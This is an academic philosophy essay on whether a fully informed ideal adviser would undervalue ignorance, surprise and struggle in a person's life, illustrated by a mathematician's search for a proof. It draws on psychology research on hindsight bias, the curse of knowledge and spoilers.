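Advice not to drink a glass of petrol is acceptable, because evidence could show the person what is in the glass and she already wants to live. Shemmer thinks that advice to try vanilla ice cream fails if the person has only ever eaten chocolate. Trying vanilla caused the adviser to prefer it, but did not reveal a means to anything the person already wants. The adviser might add that vanilla gives exactly the same delight as something the person has enjoyed before, but Shemmer replies that nobody could check whether the two experiences feel alike. He concludes that acceptable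 advice has to rest on what the person already wants, or should want, together with information that is in principle public.

Ana's search passes this test, because she already wants to find the proof. The adviser could point to her record on earlier problems and what she has said about them. A student who has never discovered anything and only wants the answer is more like the person who has eaten only chocolate. By this standard, the adviser could not want discovery for the student just because the student would love it.

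Shemmer presents results like this as a drawback of the theory. He describes wanting to see an action film, going to the latest Bond film and having a terrible time, even though it was a good action film. A drama would have been much better for him. But nothing he could have learned beforehand would have justified changing his mind, so under the theory the drama doesn't count as better for him. He thinks we must give up either the theory or our intuitions about such cases.

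This choice may be avoidable, because the adviser's record could justify trusting its advice. If a friend has been right about the last twenty films, you have good reason to trust her about the next one, even if she can't say why you'll like it and nobody has compared the feelings directly. But her record with films is little evidence that she is right about marriage or mountaineering, and an adviser who is reliable about ice cream may still be unreliable about goods that depend on ignorance and struggle.

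### Advice that spoils what it recommends

Some goods are lost if the person who would enjoy them is told why they are worth having. Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, discusses Mark Schroeder's example of Nate, who hates all parties except successful surprise parties in his honour. One is waiting for him at home, which is a reason for him to go there, but if he learns of it the surprise is ruined and the reason disappears. Someone he trusts can tell him only that he has a reason to go home.

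This advice meets Shemmer's basic requirement, because a person Nate trusts could know the whole justification. But in Shemmer's final version of the advice model, the adviser also assumes that the person learns what it wants him to want. If the adviser wants Nate to want the party, he learns about it and the surprise is ruined, so the adviser can only want him to want to go home. The theory would then count going home as good for Nate but not count the surprise as good for him, even though the surprise is the only thing that makes going home worthwhile.

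Shemmer adds disclosure because he thinks it would be crazy for an adviser to want someone simply to find himself with a desire unconnected to his plans and beliefs. That seems right about desires, but the adviser could just want Nate to have the surprise, whether or not Nate ever wants it. Dropping the requirement that Nate want it first looks like a better repair than adding disclosure.

Whether Nate can act on a reason he doesn't know is a further question. Way and Whiting, in *Reasons and Guidance*, hold that a reason must be one that a person is in general able to act on, though perhaps not here and now, just as Andy Murray can in one sense still serve when he has no racket. They also report a suggestion by McKeever and Ridge that a person who goes home on a friend's advice does act on the hidden reason, but thinks of it only as whatever worthwhile thing the friend has in mind. Way and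 Whiting worry that this would make people's own reasons opaque to them, but a surprise party seems to require that.

An adviser can also recommend a kind of experience without revealing a particular instance of it. A friend can explain why Nate should welcome surprise parties, reminding him how much he enjoyed the last two, without revealing that there is one tonight. Nate can then ask his friends never to warn him, and Ana can ask colleagues not to show her solutions to problems she is working on. Once they have asked, others can act on these requests without explaining themselves each time.

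General advice can't settle every case, though, because some searches are a waste of years. Only advice about this search would use what the adviser knows about it, and such advice gives something away even without an explanation. Suppose Ana thinks she has a 60% chance of finding the proof. The adviser would tell her to keep going in 90% of the cases in which she would succeed, and in 30% of those in which she would fail, because some failed searches are worthwhile. If it tells her to keep going, her chance of success becomes

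(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82.

In Ely, Frankel and Kamenica's model of suspense and surprise, the total variance available to someone who gives success a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). When the adviser tells Ana to keep going, hers drops from 0.24 to about 0.15, a loss of more than a third. An adviser who always told her to keep going would reveal nothing about her chances, but its advice would be useless.

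The loss occurs only if someone gives Ana the advice. An ideal adviser's wish can determine or indicate what is good for her even if she never hears of it, and a colleague who knew of the wish could keep it from her.

Innocence is easier to spoil than surprise. In *Weighting Surprise Parties*, Risberg (2016) distinguishes reasons that cease to be reasons once a person knows about them from reasons that she can't know about at all. Nate can learn that there is some reason to go home and still be surprised. But if someone tells the monk that there are ways of life he is better off not thinking about, he will probably start thinking about them.

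Advice mostly doesn't remove the need for effort, since a runner who hears that training is good for her still has to train. But it may undermine striving. If Ana learned that a colleague had a finished proof in his drawer and was keeping it from her for her own good, she might find it hard to go on as if the theorem depended on her. Paakkunainen recounts a similar example from Julia Markovits, in which a surgeon operates more successfully when she isn't thinking about the patient's life, even though that life is the reason for the operation.

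### Why Ana should care what the adviser wants

According to Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire theories is that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. Rosati argues that an ideal adviser's wishes may be alien in this way. To understand every option, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks, and these may lead it to care about different things. A man without empathy may be unmoved by what an empathetic version of himself wants for him. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and sees no need to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to.

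The comparison is a little unfair to the advice model. A chocolate-obsessed adviser who knew the man hated chocolate would presumably want him to order something else. The man without empathy is a harder case, because his adviser might want him to become kinder even though nothing he now cares about would move him to.

Rosati also claims that the full information account identifies people with their current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu's point that ideals are themselves motives seems to answer this. Her other worry is harder for him: becoming fully informed might change a person's motives, and the informed self's judgments would then have no authority for the original person. He says the changes would be beneficial, but if "beneficial" means good for the person, this reply uses the notion the account is meant to define, as the appeal to benevolence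 did.

According to Shemmer, Rosati is unsure how strong her argument is. She allows that an informed standpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made us look for one. Ana wants to know whether her approach can work, and she would be foolish to ignore the adviser on that question. Sobel makes a similar point about visitors who ask locals which restaurants are good. It would be odd for them to refuse the advice because better-informed desires seemed alien. But locals can still enjoy a meal out, while the adviser has no proofs left to find, so if it told Ana that finding this one wasn't worth another two years, she could reasonably ask how it knew.

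Ana would then be doubting whether the adviser is right. On the evidential reading, her indifference to the adviser's wishes wouldn't make them a worse guide to her good, just as a doctor can be right about a patient who ignores the advice. The constitutive reading ties the adviser's accuracy to its authority. If Ana's good must connect with what she cares about, and the adviser's wishes don't, those wishes can't be what makes something good for her.

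### Correcting for a known blind spot

A comedy writer who has heard her own joke forty times no longer finds it funny. She may keep it in the script anyway, because she knows that repetition dulls every joke and remembers how people laughed at the first reading. She can make the right decision even though her present reaction is a poor guide to how an audience will respond.

An ideal adviser could do the same. Railton's A+ knows his own psychology and the laws that govern it. If knowing everything makes a mind like Ana's undervalue discovery, the adviser knows this too and can allow for it. This is a strong reply to the charge of bias, because an adviser can judge something well without appreciating it, just as the writer can judge the joke without finding it funny again.

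But an adviser that knows it has a blind spot must also know which way it errs and by how much before it can correct its verdict. The correction would then be simple arithmetic. If the adviser knew neither, it could only become less confident, and perhaps leave a close decision to Ana's own preference.

The adviser would also need to know how much its error varies from case to case. A writer who is tired of her jokes can't assume that they were all once funny. Similarly, even if the adviser knows how much it usually undervalues discoveries, adding that amount to every search would make some dull searches look worthwhile.

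To measure the error, the adviser needs a standard other than its present reaction. It could compare how Ana valued her earlier discoveries before the idealization with how it values them now. But some of the difference may be an improvement, because the adviser may know that one of those proofs contains a mistake. A cleaner test would use cases where the extra knowledge shouldn't matter, such as knowing the final score of a match that the adviser enjoyed watching. But the adviser would then have to assume that its errors about proofs resemble its errors about matches, which is far from certain.

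On the constitutive reading, unlike the evidential one, it is unclear what a correction would aim at, because there is no separate fact that could make the uncorrected wish mistaken. A defender could say that only the corrected wish counts, meaning what the adviser would want if it fully appreciated her search. But the theory would then rely on a second adviser who does appreciate the search, and would need to explain how such an adviser is possible.

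A fully informed adviser would, by definition, know the direction and size of its own error. But anyone trying to predict its verdict has to rely on evidence about whether knowing more makes ordinary people undervalue ignorance and struggle.

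## Whether well-informed judges undervalue ignorance and struggle

Psychologists have run many experiments on ordinary people who know something that others don't, though they can't run one on an ideal adviser. The results bear on premise 5, which holds that an adviser who can't appreciate ignorance and struggle will give them too little weight. Some experiments test how well informed people can work out what uninformed people think, and others test whether people underestimate how much they will enjoy not knowing something. These are separate questions, because a judge could know exactly how unsure Ana was and still be wrong about whether being unsure was good for her.

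### Working out what others don't know

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a classic 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, about 370 students read short accounts of obscure events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while the rest also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, though for most of them it was false.

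In one group, students who had read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students who had read an outcome thought it likelier than those who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading an outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats at 4.3 if they had read no outcome and 5.8 if they had read that the British won.

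Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and tried to answer as if they didn't know it, but the outcome still shifted their estimates by 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere who hadn't been told the outcome had answered, and knowing the outcome shifted their guesses by 8.7 points. An adviser with the same weakness would look back at Ana's early notes, see the hints that led to the proof, and think she must have been more hopeful than she was.

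FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study, of which one succeeded and two failed. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully replicated the second experiment with 890 people. One of the failures, a preregistered study by Seda and colleagues (2025), *Hindsight Bias*, concluded that the original has low replicability. Chen's team also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias is probably real, since it also appears with quite different materials, but Fischhoff's specific figures deserve less confidence.

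Economists wondered whether money would cure it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, first had 51 business students predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from investors' reports. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and earned a dollar each time they guessed the first group's average prediction to within 10%. Their guesses leaned towards the actual earnings. The paper describes the lean with a simple formula:

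guess = *w* × (what the informed person knows) + (1 − *w*) × (what the uninformed person predicts).

*w* is 0 if informed people set their extra knowledge aside completely, and 1 if they assume that everyone knows what they know. Among 32 students who guessed alone, *w* was above 0, and the 13 who learned the right answer after every guess did no better than the 19 who didn't. But the bias fell by about half when groups of nine informed students traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction.

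We can use the formula to work out how this bias would affect a judgment of Ana's search. Suppose she will find the proof, her adviser knows this, and *w* is 0.5. In Ely, Frankel and Kamenica's model of suspense and surprise, if Ana thinks her probability of success is *p*, the suspense available to her grows with *p*(1 − *p*) and her surprise on succeeding grows with (1 − *p*)².

| Ana's own estimate | Adviser's guess at her estimate | Suspense: actual | Suspense: as the adviser sees it | Surprise: actual | Surprise: as the adviser sees it |
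| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The adviser underrates her surprise however likely she thought she was to succeed. But it overrates her suspense if she thought she would probably fail, because it imagines her in real doubt when she had nearly given up hope. So even a bias with a regular cause can push the verdict in different directions.

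### Tapped songs and muffled words

In an unpublished 1990 study, Elizabeth Newton had people tap the rhythm of a song from a list of 25 familiar ones while others tried to name it. *Auditory hindsight bias* (Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) reports that listeners rarely succeeded, although tappers expected them to name about half the songs. The tapper presumably hears the tune in her head while she taps and can't hear the taps without it.

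Bernstein and colleagues ran a version with recordings of words, muffled until few people could make them out. Some participants tried to identify the muffled words. Others heard each word clearly first and then estimated what percentage of their peers would recognize the muffled version. (In the first experiment, everyone did both.)

| Material | Participants | Peers who identified it | Estimate by those who knew it |
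| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words | 78 | 19% | 54% |
| Words, after a warning about the bias | 17 | 9% | 48% |
| Sentences | 44 | 6% | 57% |
| Less muffled words | 49 | 49% | 78% |

People's estimates rose when the words became easier, as the last row shows, so they were not simply guessing "about half". The warning made no detectable difference, but with seven people making the estimates, only a large effect would have been detectable. Bernstein and colleagues cite other research in which considering alternative explanations, or deliberately taking another person's perspective, reduced or removed the bias.

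Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, suggest that knowledgeable people need to do more than rely less on their own experience to judge what others know. In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, learned the answers, and estimated what percentage of people who hadn't studied the questions would know each one. They went through the list three times. By the third round, they could answer 88% of the questions, up from 43%, and their average estimate had risen from 53% to 57%, although only 44% of a comparison group's answers were correct.

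They also became slightly worse at telling which questions were hard. The correlation between their estimates and the questions' actual difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. On the first round, a student who struggled with a question had a useful sign that others would too. By the third, she answered nearly everything quickly and no longer had that sign. Later experiments in the paper got participants to rely less on their own knowledge, but this did not make them more accurate.

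An adviser with this blind spot could not correct it just by subtracting 13 points from every estimate, because that would not restore a lost sense of which problems are hard. A good memory would help more. If the students had recorded how long each question took them at first, they could have consulted that record. Ana's adviser has such a record only for her earlier problems.

Suppose the adviser does underestimate how hard the proof is to find. On Bradford's account, difficulty adds to the value of an achievement, so the adviser would value Ana's less. It would also expect the search to be less painful, and perhaps shorter, which would make it more willing to let her continue. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

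### Whether people know how much they enjoy not knowing

Research on pleasure supports Premise 5 more directly. *The pleasures of uncertainty* (Wilson and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments in which something pleasant happened to people and some of them then had trouble making sense of it. In one, people received an unexpected dollar coin attached to a card whose text was either easy or hard to understand. In another, people watched an uplifting film based on a true story and then read two accounts of what later happened to the main character. Those who didn't find out which account was true stayed in a good mood for longer. Yet when others imagined being in these situations, they overwhelmingly preferred certainty and tended to expect that it would make them happier.

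Bowen Ruan, Christopher Hsee and Zoe Lu found something similar in 2018 with much smaller mysteries. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, one group read that three types of mammal undergo menopause and then read which three. Another group had to try to name them before learning the answer (killer whales, pilot whales and humans), and most spent about 12 seconds not knowing. The group that had to guess liked the experience significantly more. In a second experiment, people looked at pictures of 24 cities, and those who guessed each city before seeing its name enjoyed themselves more than those who saw it at once. When participants could choose, most took the answer immediately.

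A third line of research concerns things people once knew and have forgotten. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A “Present” for the Future*, had 135 students make time capsules at the start of the summer, with notes on a recent conversation, three songs they were listening to and an extract from an essay. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Rediscovering Our Mundane Moments Brings Us Unexpected Pleasure*, the students opened them three months later and found them much more interesting than they had predicted. In another of the studies, only 27% of people chose to write about a recent conversation when they could watch a talk-show interview instead, but when it came to choosing which to revisit a month later, 58% wanted the conversation. The people who most overestimated how much they would remember also most underestimated how interesting the account would be. (Data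 in some other papers by one co-author, Francesca Gino, have come under suspicion. Zhang states on Many Co-Authors, a site that records who handled the data in Gino's joint papers, that she and Kim alone collected and analysed the data for this one.)

All three sets of results point in the direction that premise 5 requires, since people undervalued not knowing. But these people were not well-informed judges. The participants who asked for the answer at once did not know it and wanted to. If anything, the results favour an ideal adviser. A+ knows the laws of psychology, including whatever is true in these findings, so it would know that Ana will enjoy a puzzle more than she expects and could advise her not to look up the answer.

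The stakes were also tiny. One can't extrapolate from twelve seconds of wondering about whales to two years of wondering about a theorem. It also isn't safe to rely heavily on any single result of this kind. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 of 28 original studies met the criteria for successful replication.

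### Whether spoilers spoil

People often try to avoid learning how a story ends. Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011), in *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, tested whether avoiding spoilers is worthwhile. Their 819 participants, mostly women from a university subject pool, each read three of twelve short stories by authors such as Agatha Christie, Roald Dahl and Anton Chekhov. They read one story without a spoiler, one after a separate paragraph that gave away the ending, and one with such a paragraph built in as its opening.

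Readers rated stories in all three genres higher on a ten-point scale when they came with a separate spoiler. Mysteries scored 7.29 with the spoiler and 6.60 without, stories with an ironic twist 6.20 and 5.79, and literary stories 5.50 and 5.03. The differences are small, but most people would predict the opposite. Putting the spoiler in the story's first paragraph made no difference. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that readers who find a revelation there expect the author to reveal something else later.

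Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum got the opposite result in 2015. In Medical Xpress (2019), Rosenbaum says that readers generally find unspoiled short stories more fun, moving, suspenseful and enjoyable. The pair's later work on film and television found only small, qualified effects. The teams used different kinds of spoiler, which may explain part of the conflict. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either team, but both teams' results suggest that knowing the ending changes enjoyment much less than people fear.

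If so, an adviser who knows how everything ends and gives suspense little weight may be judging it correctly. Most of a story's value apparently lies in things a reader can enjoy while knowing the outcome. But a reader who knows the ending still has a good deal to find out, such as how the detective works out who did it, whereas Ruan's participants had nothing left to wonder about once they had the answer. Ana's search resembles the story if she learns only that she will succeed, but it resembles the question about mammals if someone hands her the whole proof.

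Leavitt and Christenfeld also point out that false beliefs about spoilers could persist because nobody can read the same story for the first time both knowing and not knowing the ending. Readers therefore can't compare the two experiences for themselves. An adviser on the amnesia model, who forgets each life before living the next, could make that comparison.

### Effort and setbacks

Evidence about effort raises the different problem of deciding who is mistaken. In experiments published in 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found that people put a higher value on things they had assembled or folded themselves, including plain IKEA boxes and clumsy origami. They called this the IKEA effect. The makers thought their amateur work was about as valuable as an expert's and expected other people to agree. The effect faded when the makers failed to finish the object or took it apart.

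This could mean that outsiders overlook something good about making things, or equally that makers overrate what they have made. The price someone will pay for a box doesn't separate the value of the box from the value of having built it, and the second is what matters for Ana. She could be right to be glad that she found her proof even if she is wrong to think it elegant. An adviser who dismissed her pride as a bias might discard evidence about the value of the search along with her exaggeration about the proof.

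Psychologists also describe an effort paradox, in which people avoid effort yet value some things because of it. Bradford's home bakers and Nguyen's racquetball players fit this pattern well. But the pattern concerns what people pursue and prize, so it leaves open how good the effort is for them.

Judges who look at hardship from outside tend to overestimate how unhappy it will make people. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) review studies in which students made this mistake about being assigned to an undesirable dormitory, couples about the two months after a break-up, and junior professors about the five years after being refused tenure. A judge who made it about Ana would think a failed search worse for her than it would be, and would give her the proof too readily. But again, the people in these studies were predicting their own futures with little information. An adviser who knew how Ana would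 feel after failing would not need to predict it.

### Language models that stand in for the ignorant

A language model could in principle imitate someone who knows less than it does. If a user asks it to answer a test as a struggling student would, its task is much like that of Fischhoff's students when they tried to ignore the outcome, because the instruction does not remove what the model learned in training. Its answers might be too good, or wrong in ways that no student's would be.

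Tullis and Feder's two measures suggest how to check. A simulated student could get the same score as real students, say 44%, while failing on different questions. That simulation could predict a class average but couldn't identify what students find hard. Even a simulation that passed both checks would show only that the model can reproduce the answers of someone who doesn't know, not what being stuck is like for a student or what it is worth.

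Developers can also train a language model only on texts written before a chosen date. If all its texts predate 1914, with no later prefaces or misdated files among them, it has no account of the First World War to suppress. This is a better way to produce ignorance than telling a model to pretend, but it is not much like forgetting, because the model never had the missing knowledge. On the amnesia model, the adviser regains its knowledge and has to judge the ignorant period afterwards.

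Training the same model further on later texts would add the knowledge, but might not give it any memory of its earlier state. It might reconstruct that state as badly as a human who has read the outcome. But the developers could keep a copy of the earlier model and ask it how likely a war seemed. Comparing its answer with the later model's guess at that answer would measure *w* directly. Fischhoff had to use separate groups of students because he couldn't return anyone to the state they were in before they read the outcome. The comparison would help with mistakes about what the ignorant believe, but not with mistakes about how good ignorance is for them.

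### Knowing that it ends well

An adviser could err by tolerating too much struggle, a risk that people who fear it would abolish struggle tend to overlook. Someone who knows that a struggle ends well may find it hard to take the fear it involves seriously. A parent who watches a recording of her son's rescue from a cliff, with him sitting beside her, does not feel what she felt on the day.

Bar-Anan, Wilson and Gilbert (2009), in *The Feeling of Uncertainty Intensifies Affective Reactions*, give some reason to think that certainty makes bad experiences as well as good ones less intense. Students watched five-minute film clips and read lines aloud at intervals. Some read lines such as "I see what's happening", and others read lines such as "I'm not sure what's happening", so everyone had the same information and only the feeling of certainty differed. In the first study, 51 students watched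 a pleasant clip, and those who read the uncertain lines liked it more. In the second, 52 watched a clip about homeless people in New York, and those who read the uncertain lines found it more unpleasant. A third study, with 100 students, used both kinds of clip. Its effect on the unpleasant clip was too weak to be significant alone, but was significant when the results were combined with those of the second study.

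A fourth study, with 31 students and only pleasant clips, suggested that curiosity explains the effect. Curiosity more plausibly explains why people enjoy a sports film than why they dread a diagnosis, so the result for bad experiences is less well supported. If that result holds, an adviser who has lost the feeling of uncertainty would underrate both Ana's hope and her dread. Whether the adviser then undervalued her search would depend on how much of each she felt.

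Research on workplace accidents provides a close parallel. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes David Woods and colleagues, who warn that knowing how an incident ended "trivializes the situation confronting the practitioners" and makes reviewers miss the dilemmas and uncertainties the practitioners faced. Fischhoff compares hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which can hide all the places where someone entering at the front might get lost. An adviser who starts from Ana's finished proof may see one path through and no reason for her to despair in the eighteenth month.

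This error would lead the adviser to leave too much hardship in place. It is especially likely when only successful searches come to mind. If Ana has a 60% chance of finding the proof, four in ten people in her position go through the bad months without making the discovery, and an adviser who remembers only her own success would overlook them. A fully informed adviser knows how Ana's search will go, and so need not make this mistake about her. But anyone making a general rule about which struggles to leave in people's lives would have to count the failures too.

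### Contempt for limited lives

Sobel suggests that an adviser used to its own perfection might think the actual person would be better off dead, just as people might think they would be better off dead if they had severe brain damage. If Sobel is right, the adviser's error would be larger.

The comparison relies on a judgment that people tend to get wrong. The people in Wilson and Gilbert's examples consistently expected a loss to hurt more than it did. Their losses were less terrible, but someone imagining life after an accident might well make the same error. The adviser may also be repeating the mistake of the idealized man who would rather die than become stupider, since Ana never had the powers that the adviser would miss. And the adviser began as Ana and can remember thinking her life well worth living, which is evidence against its contempt.

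An adviser's contempt for human lives need not affect its choice between the search and the gift. Suppose Ana's life would really be worth 100 with the search and 95 with the gift, on a scale where a score below zero is worse than no life at all. An adviser who subtracted 200 from the value of every human life would score them at −100 and −105. It would be disastrously wrong about whether Ana should go on living, but it would still correctly conclude that she should find the proof herself. If human lives instead all looked much the same to the adviser, as two anthills do to most people, the five-point gap might shrink to a twentieth of a point, and the slightest error elsewhere could determine which option it preferred.

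### What carries over to an ideal adviser

Some of these findings do not apply to an ideal adviser, because it makes no errors in reasoning. Camerer and colleagues show that a positive *w* violates the law of iterated expectations, a theorem of probability. Someone who knows everything a less informed person knows, and more, should estimate that person's forecast without shifting it towards the truth, so *w* is zero for a perfect reasoner. Even if students are bad at guessing what other students think, Railton's A+ would know exactly how likely Ana thought she was to succeed.

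The causes of the human error also matter. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study, describes work from 2023 in which people misremembered their old estimates both after learning the right answers and after learning the answers to other questions in the same field. They also got better at estimating new cases. The bias may therefore be partly a side effect of learning in a mind that overwrites its old opinions, whereas an adviser with a perfect memory could keep the old opinion alongside the new one. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective on the field, says the bias arises when people don't realize how much an event has changed the way they see the world, but the adviser would realize this.

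The experiments are much more relevant to non-ideal advisers, such as a committee of experts or an AI trained on human judgments. Warnings, payment and feedback did little to improve ordinary people's judgments, so an adviser's good intentions would probably not be enough. Records made at the time, such as Ana's diary from the search, look more promising.

No theorem like the law of iterated expectations determines how much an hour of hope is worth once someone knows the hope was mistaken. An adviser could reason perfectly, know Ana's state of mind at every moment, and still care too little or too much about it. The experiments can't rule out either error, because they need something to check a judgment against. A participant's own mood or rating can serve as that check for a dollar coin or a short story. The obvious check for two years of Ana's life is what she says about them afterwards,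 when she already knows how they ended.

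## What the objection costs different theories of well-being

Suppose Ana's ideal adviser wants someone to give her the proof, but only because knowing the proof has dulled the adviser's sense of what finding it would be like. On the evidential reading, the adviser is mistaken and others can try to allow for the mistake, but on the constitutive reading, the adviser's wish makes it better for Ana to be given the proof.

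### An error to estimate or a wrong fact

On the evidential reading, even a biased adviser can be useful. Suppose the odds that the search is better for Ana than the gift are even before the adviser speaks. Because it undervalues discovery, the adviser recommends the search in only 60% of the cases where the search is better, but it recommends the gift in 90% of those where the gift is better. If it recommends the gift, the probability that the search is better falls to

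(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

If the adviser recommends the search, the probability rises to about 0.86. This second recommendation is stronger evidence because it goes against the adviser's known bias. Nobody knows the real percentages, and the psychological experiments don't settle the direction of the bias, but these are ordinary problems with an imperfect source.

The constitutive reading has no such remedy, and the problem it faces depends on how the adviser fails. If the adviser is impossible, the theory relies on an "if" statement that starts from an impossibility. On David Lewis's influential account, all such statements are trivially true. It would then be true that the adviser would prefer the search and also true that the adviser would prefer the gift, so each would be better for Ana than the other. If the adviser is possible but has no preference, there is no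 fact about which is better for her. Such gaps could be common, since nearly every life contains some surprises. If the adviser has a distorted preference, there is a fact about which is better, but anyone who thinks discovery matters will think the theory has picked the wrong one.

### Why idealize at all

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions whether the constitutive reading gives anyone a reason to improve the adviser. As Sobel summarizes the argument, it makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If whatever the watch showed were the correct time, a dying battery would not be a defect. Similarly, it makes sense to inform Ana's desires if they are meant to match an independent truth about her good. If her desires create that truth, it is unclear why they need improving. Enoch concludes that theorists who ground a person's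 good in desires face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but doing so gives hopeless results. Idealized desires give better results, but the only good reasons for relying on them assume that a person's good doesn't depend on desire.

Sobel replies that the idealization does aim at an independent fact, which is what an option would be like, but that this is not itself a fact about value. A desire formed on a false picture of an option isn't really for that option, so correcting the picture fits the idea that desires determine a person's good. Similarly, researchers testing which ice cream people like best can correct for the taste of toothpaste without knowing which flavour will win. Sobel adds that someone who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose wishes are so hard to discover. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing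 Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer handles cases where extra knowledge distorts the adviser's sense of an option better than one might expect, because it requires that sense to be accurate rather than as informed as possible. A theorist could therefore withhold the proof from the adviser while it considers Ana's search, on the ground that a sense of the search without its uncertainty is inaccurate. This partly answers Baker's worry that choosing the relevant facts in advance is circular, since a theorist can say that the search would be suspenseful without assuming that suspense is good for Ana.

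Sometimes, though, a fact that makes the adviser's forecast more accurate also keeps the adviser from feeling what the person will feel. If Ana's present approach leads nowhere, an accurate forecast of her next six months has to include that, but an adviser who knows it can't share the hope she will feel during those months. Sidgwick wanted the forecast to be both intellectual and emotional, and here the two parts require different information. The adviser would have to consider them in turn, as it does on the amnesia model.

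The answer fails if the adviser remembers the excitement of the search perfectly but now finds it silly. Such an adviser has the option "squarely and accurately in mind", which is all that Sobel's rationale requires. A defender who calls its preference for the gift a mistake must say that the search has a value the adviser fails to register, which makes the adviser like Enoch's watch. The defender could instead accept the preference. That is not absurd, since people sometimes rightly outgrow enthusiasms, but it means giving up the claim that the adviser has undervalued anything.

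The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides of this debate overlook how many roles idealization can play. He thinks theories that base a person's good on their attitudes must idealize those attitudes, but not in the usual way.

### Lives that cannot be ranked

A defender can also accept that the adviser sometimes has no verdict. Just as a good definition of baldness leaves some borderline cases, a good theory of well-being may leave some pairs of lives unranked. If some versions of the fully informed Ana would choose the search and others the gift, perhaps neither is better for her.

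In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, Tiberius reaches a similar conclusion without using a fully informed adviser. She holds that a person has a set of roughly equally good possible lives rather than a single best one. A young person might do about equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, but the comparison changes once that person has practised law for twenty years.

This seems right about many choices, but the adviser might be silent for another reason. One way to check is to vary how much time and health the search would take. If it would take Ana two more weeks, the search is probably better for her than the gift. If it would take thirty years and wreck her health, the gift is clearly better. Somewhere in between, the two may be impossible to rank. An adviser with little idea of what finding the proof would be worth might be silent over most of this range, even where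 the answer is fairly obvious. Its silence would then come from its own limits, not from any real difficulty in ranking the lives.

Nor does the reply help with an adviser who has a distorted preference. That adviser ranks the two lives, and ranks them wrongly.

### Asking for less information

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments count only against theories that require a person to know everything about her options. He describes a wider family of theories by comparing goodness to colour. A thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of viewer under certain conditions, and a thing is good for Ana if it would look good to her under the right conditions. The brightest possible light is bad for judging colour because glare washes the colour out. Similarly, the best conditions for judging a life may involve less than full information.

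Someone in what Rosati calls "ordinary optimal conditions" is calm and has whatever information is available. Under these conditions Ana wouldn't have the proof, so she could still look forward to finding it. She would also have only her normal abilities, so finding it would still be hard.

However, someone can give Ana the proof only if it already exists. It is unclear whether a proof in a colleague's drawer counts as available. If it does, the original objection returns. If it doesn't, the colleague's knowledge that her approach is hopeless presumably doesn't count either, and Ana would have to judge without it. A calm Ana might also give too little weight to the bad months, since distress is a large part of what they are like.

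The appeal to available information works less well for innocence. Information about life outside a monastery is easy to get, so a monk who has the available information is no longer innocent. If "available" means only what he can find in the monastery's library, his wish to stay counts fully, even though he has never considered leaving.

Rosati has also proposed a two-level test. As Sobel describes it, the test relies on the desires people would have under whatever idealized conditions they themselves find authoritative when they are sober and aware. Ana might trust a fully informed adviser about whether her approach can work, but not about what finding the proof would be worth. Sensible people treat experts in roughly this way, but the test makes Ana's good depend partly on whom she would trust, and a sober, well-meaning person can trust the wrong adviser. Rosati doesn't use the test to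 defend a desire theory, and she later wrote that there are "pretty conclusive reasons to reject" any such theory of welfare.

### Leaving attitudes as they are

Eden Lin argued in 2019 that theories of this kind needn't idealize at all. He proposed that whether something is good for a person depends on her attitude towards it when she actually gets it. Pineapple is good for someone who will like it when he eats it, even if he has no wish to try it now. This suits surprises especially, because Nate doesn't have to want his party before he walks in on it. It also suits discovery and achievement, provided that Ana values finding the proof when she finds it, because no fully informed adviser has to appreciate her search.

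The drawback of unidealized theories is that they give authority to badly informed attitudes. Heathwood reports that philosophers generally regard defective desires as a decisive objection to theories based on actual desires. In one of his examples, someone wants a job only because they are prone to guilt, and would be better off without the desire. Ana may similarly keep searching for the proof only because she would feel guilty about giving up after two years. If she still wants to find it, an unidealized theory may have to count finding it as good for her.

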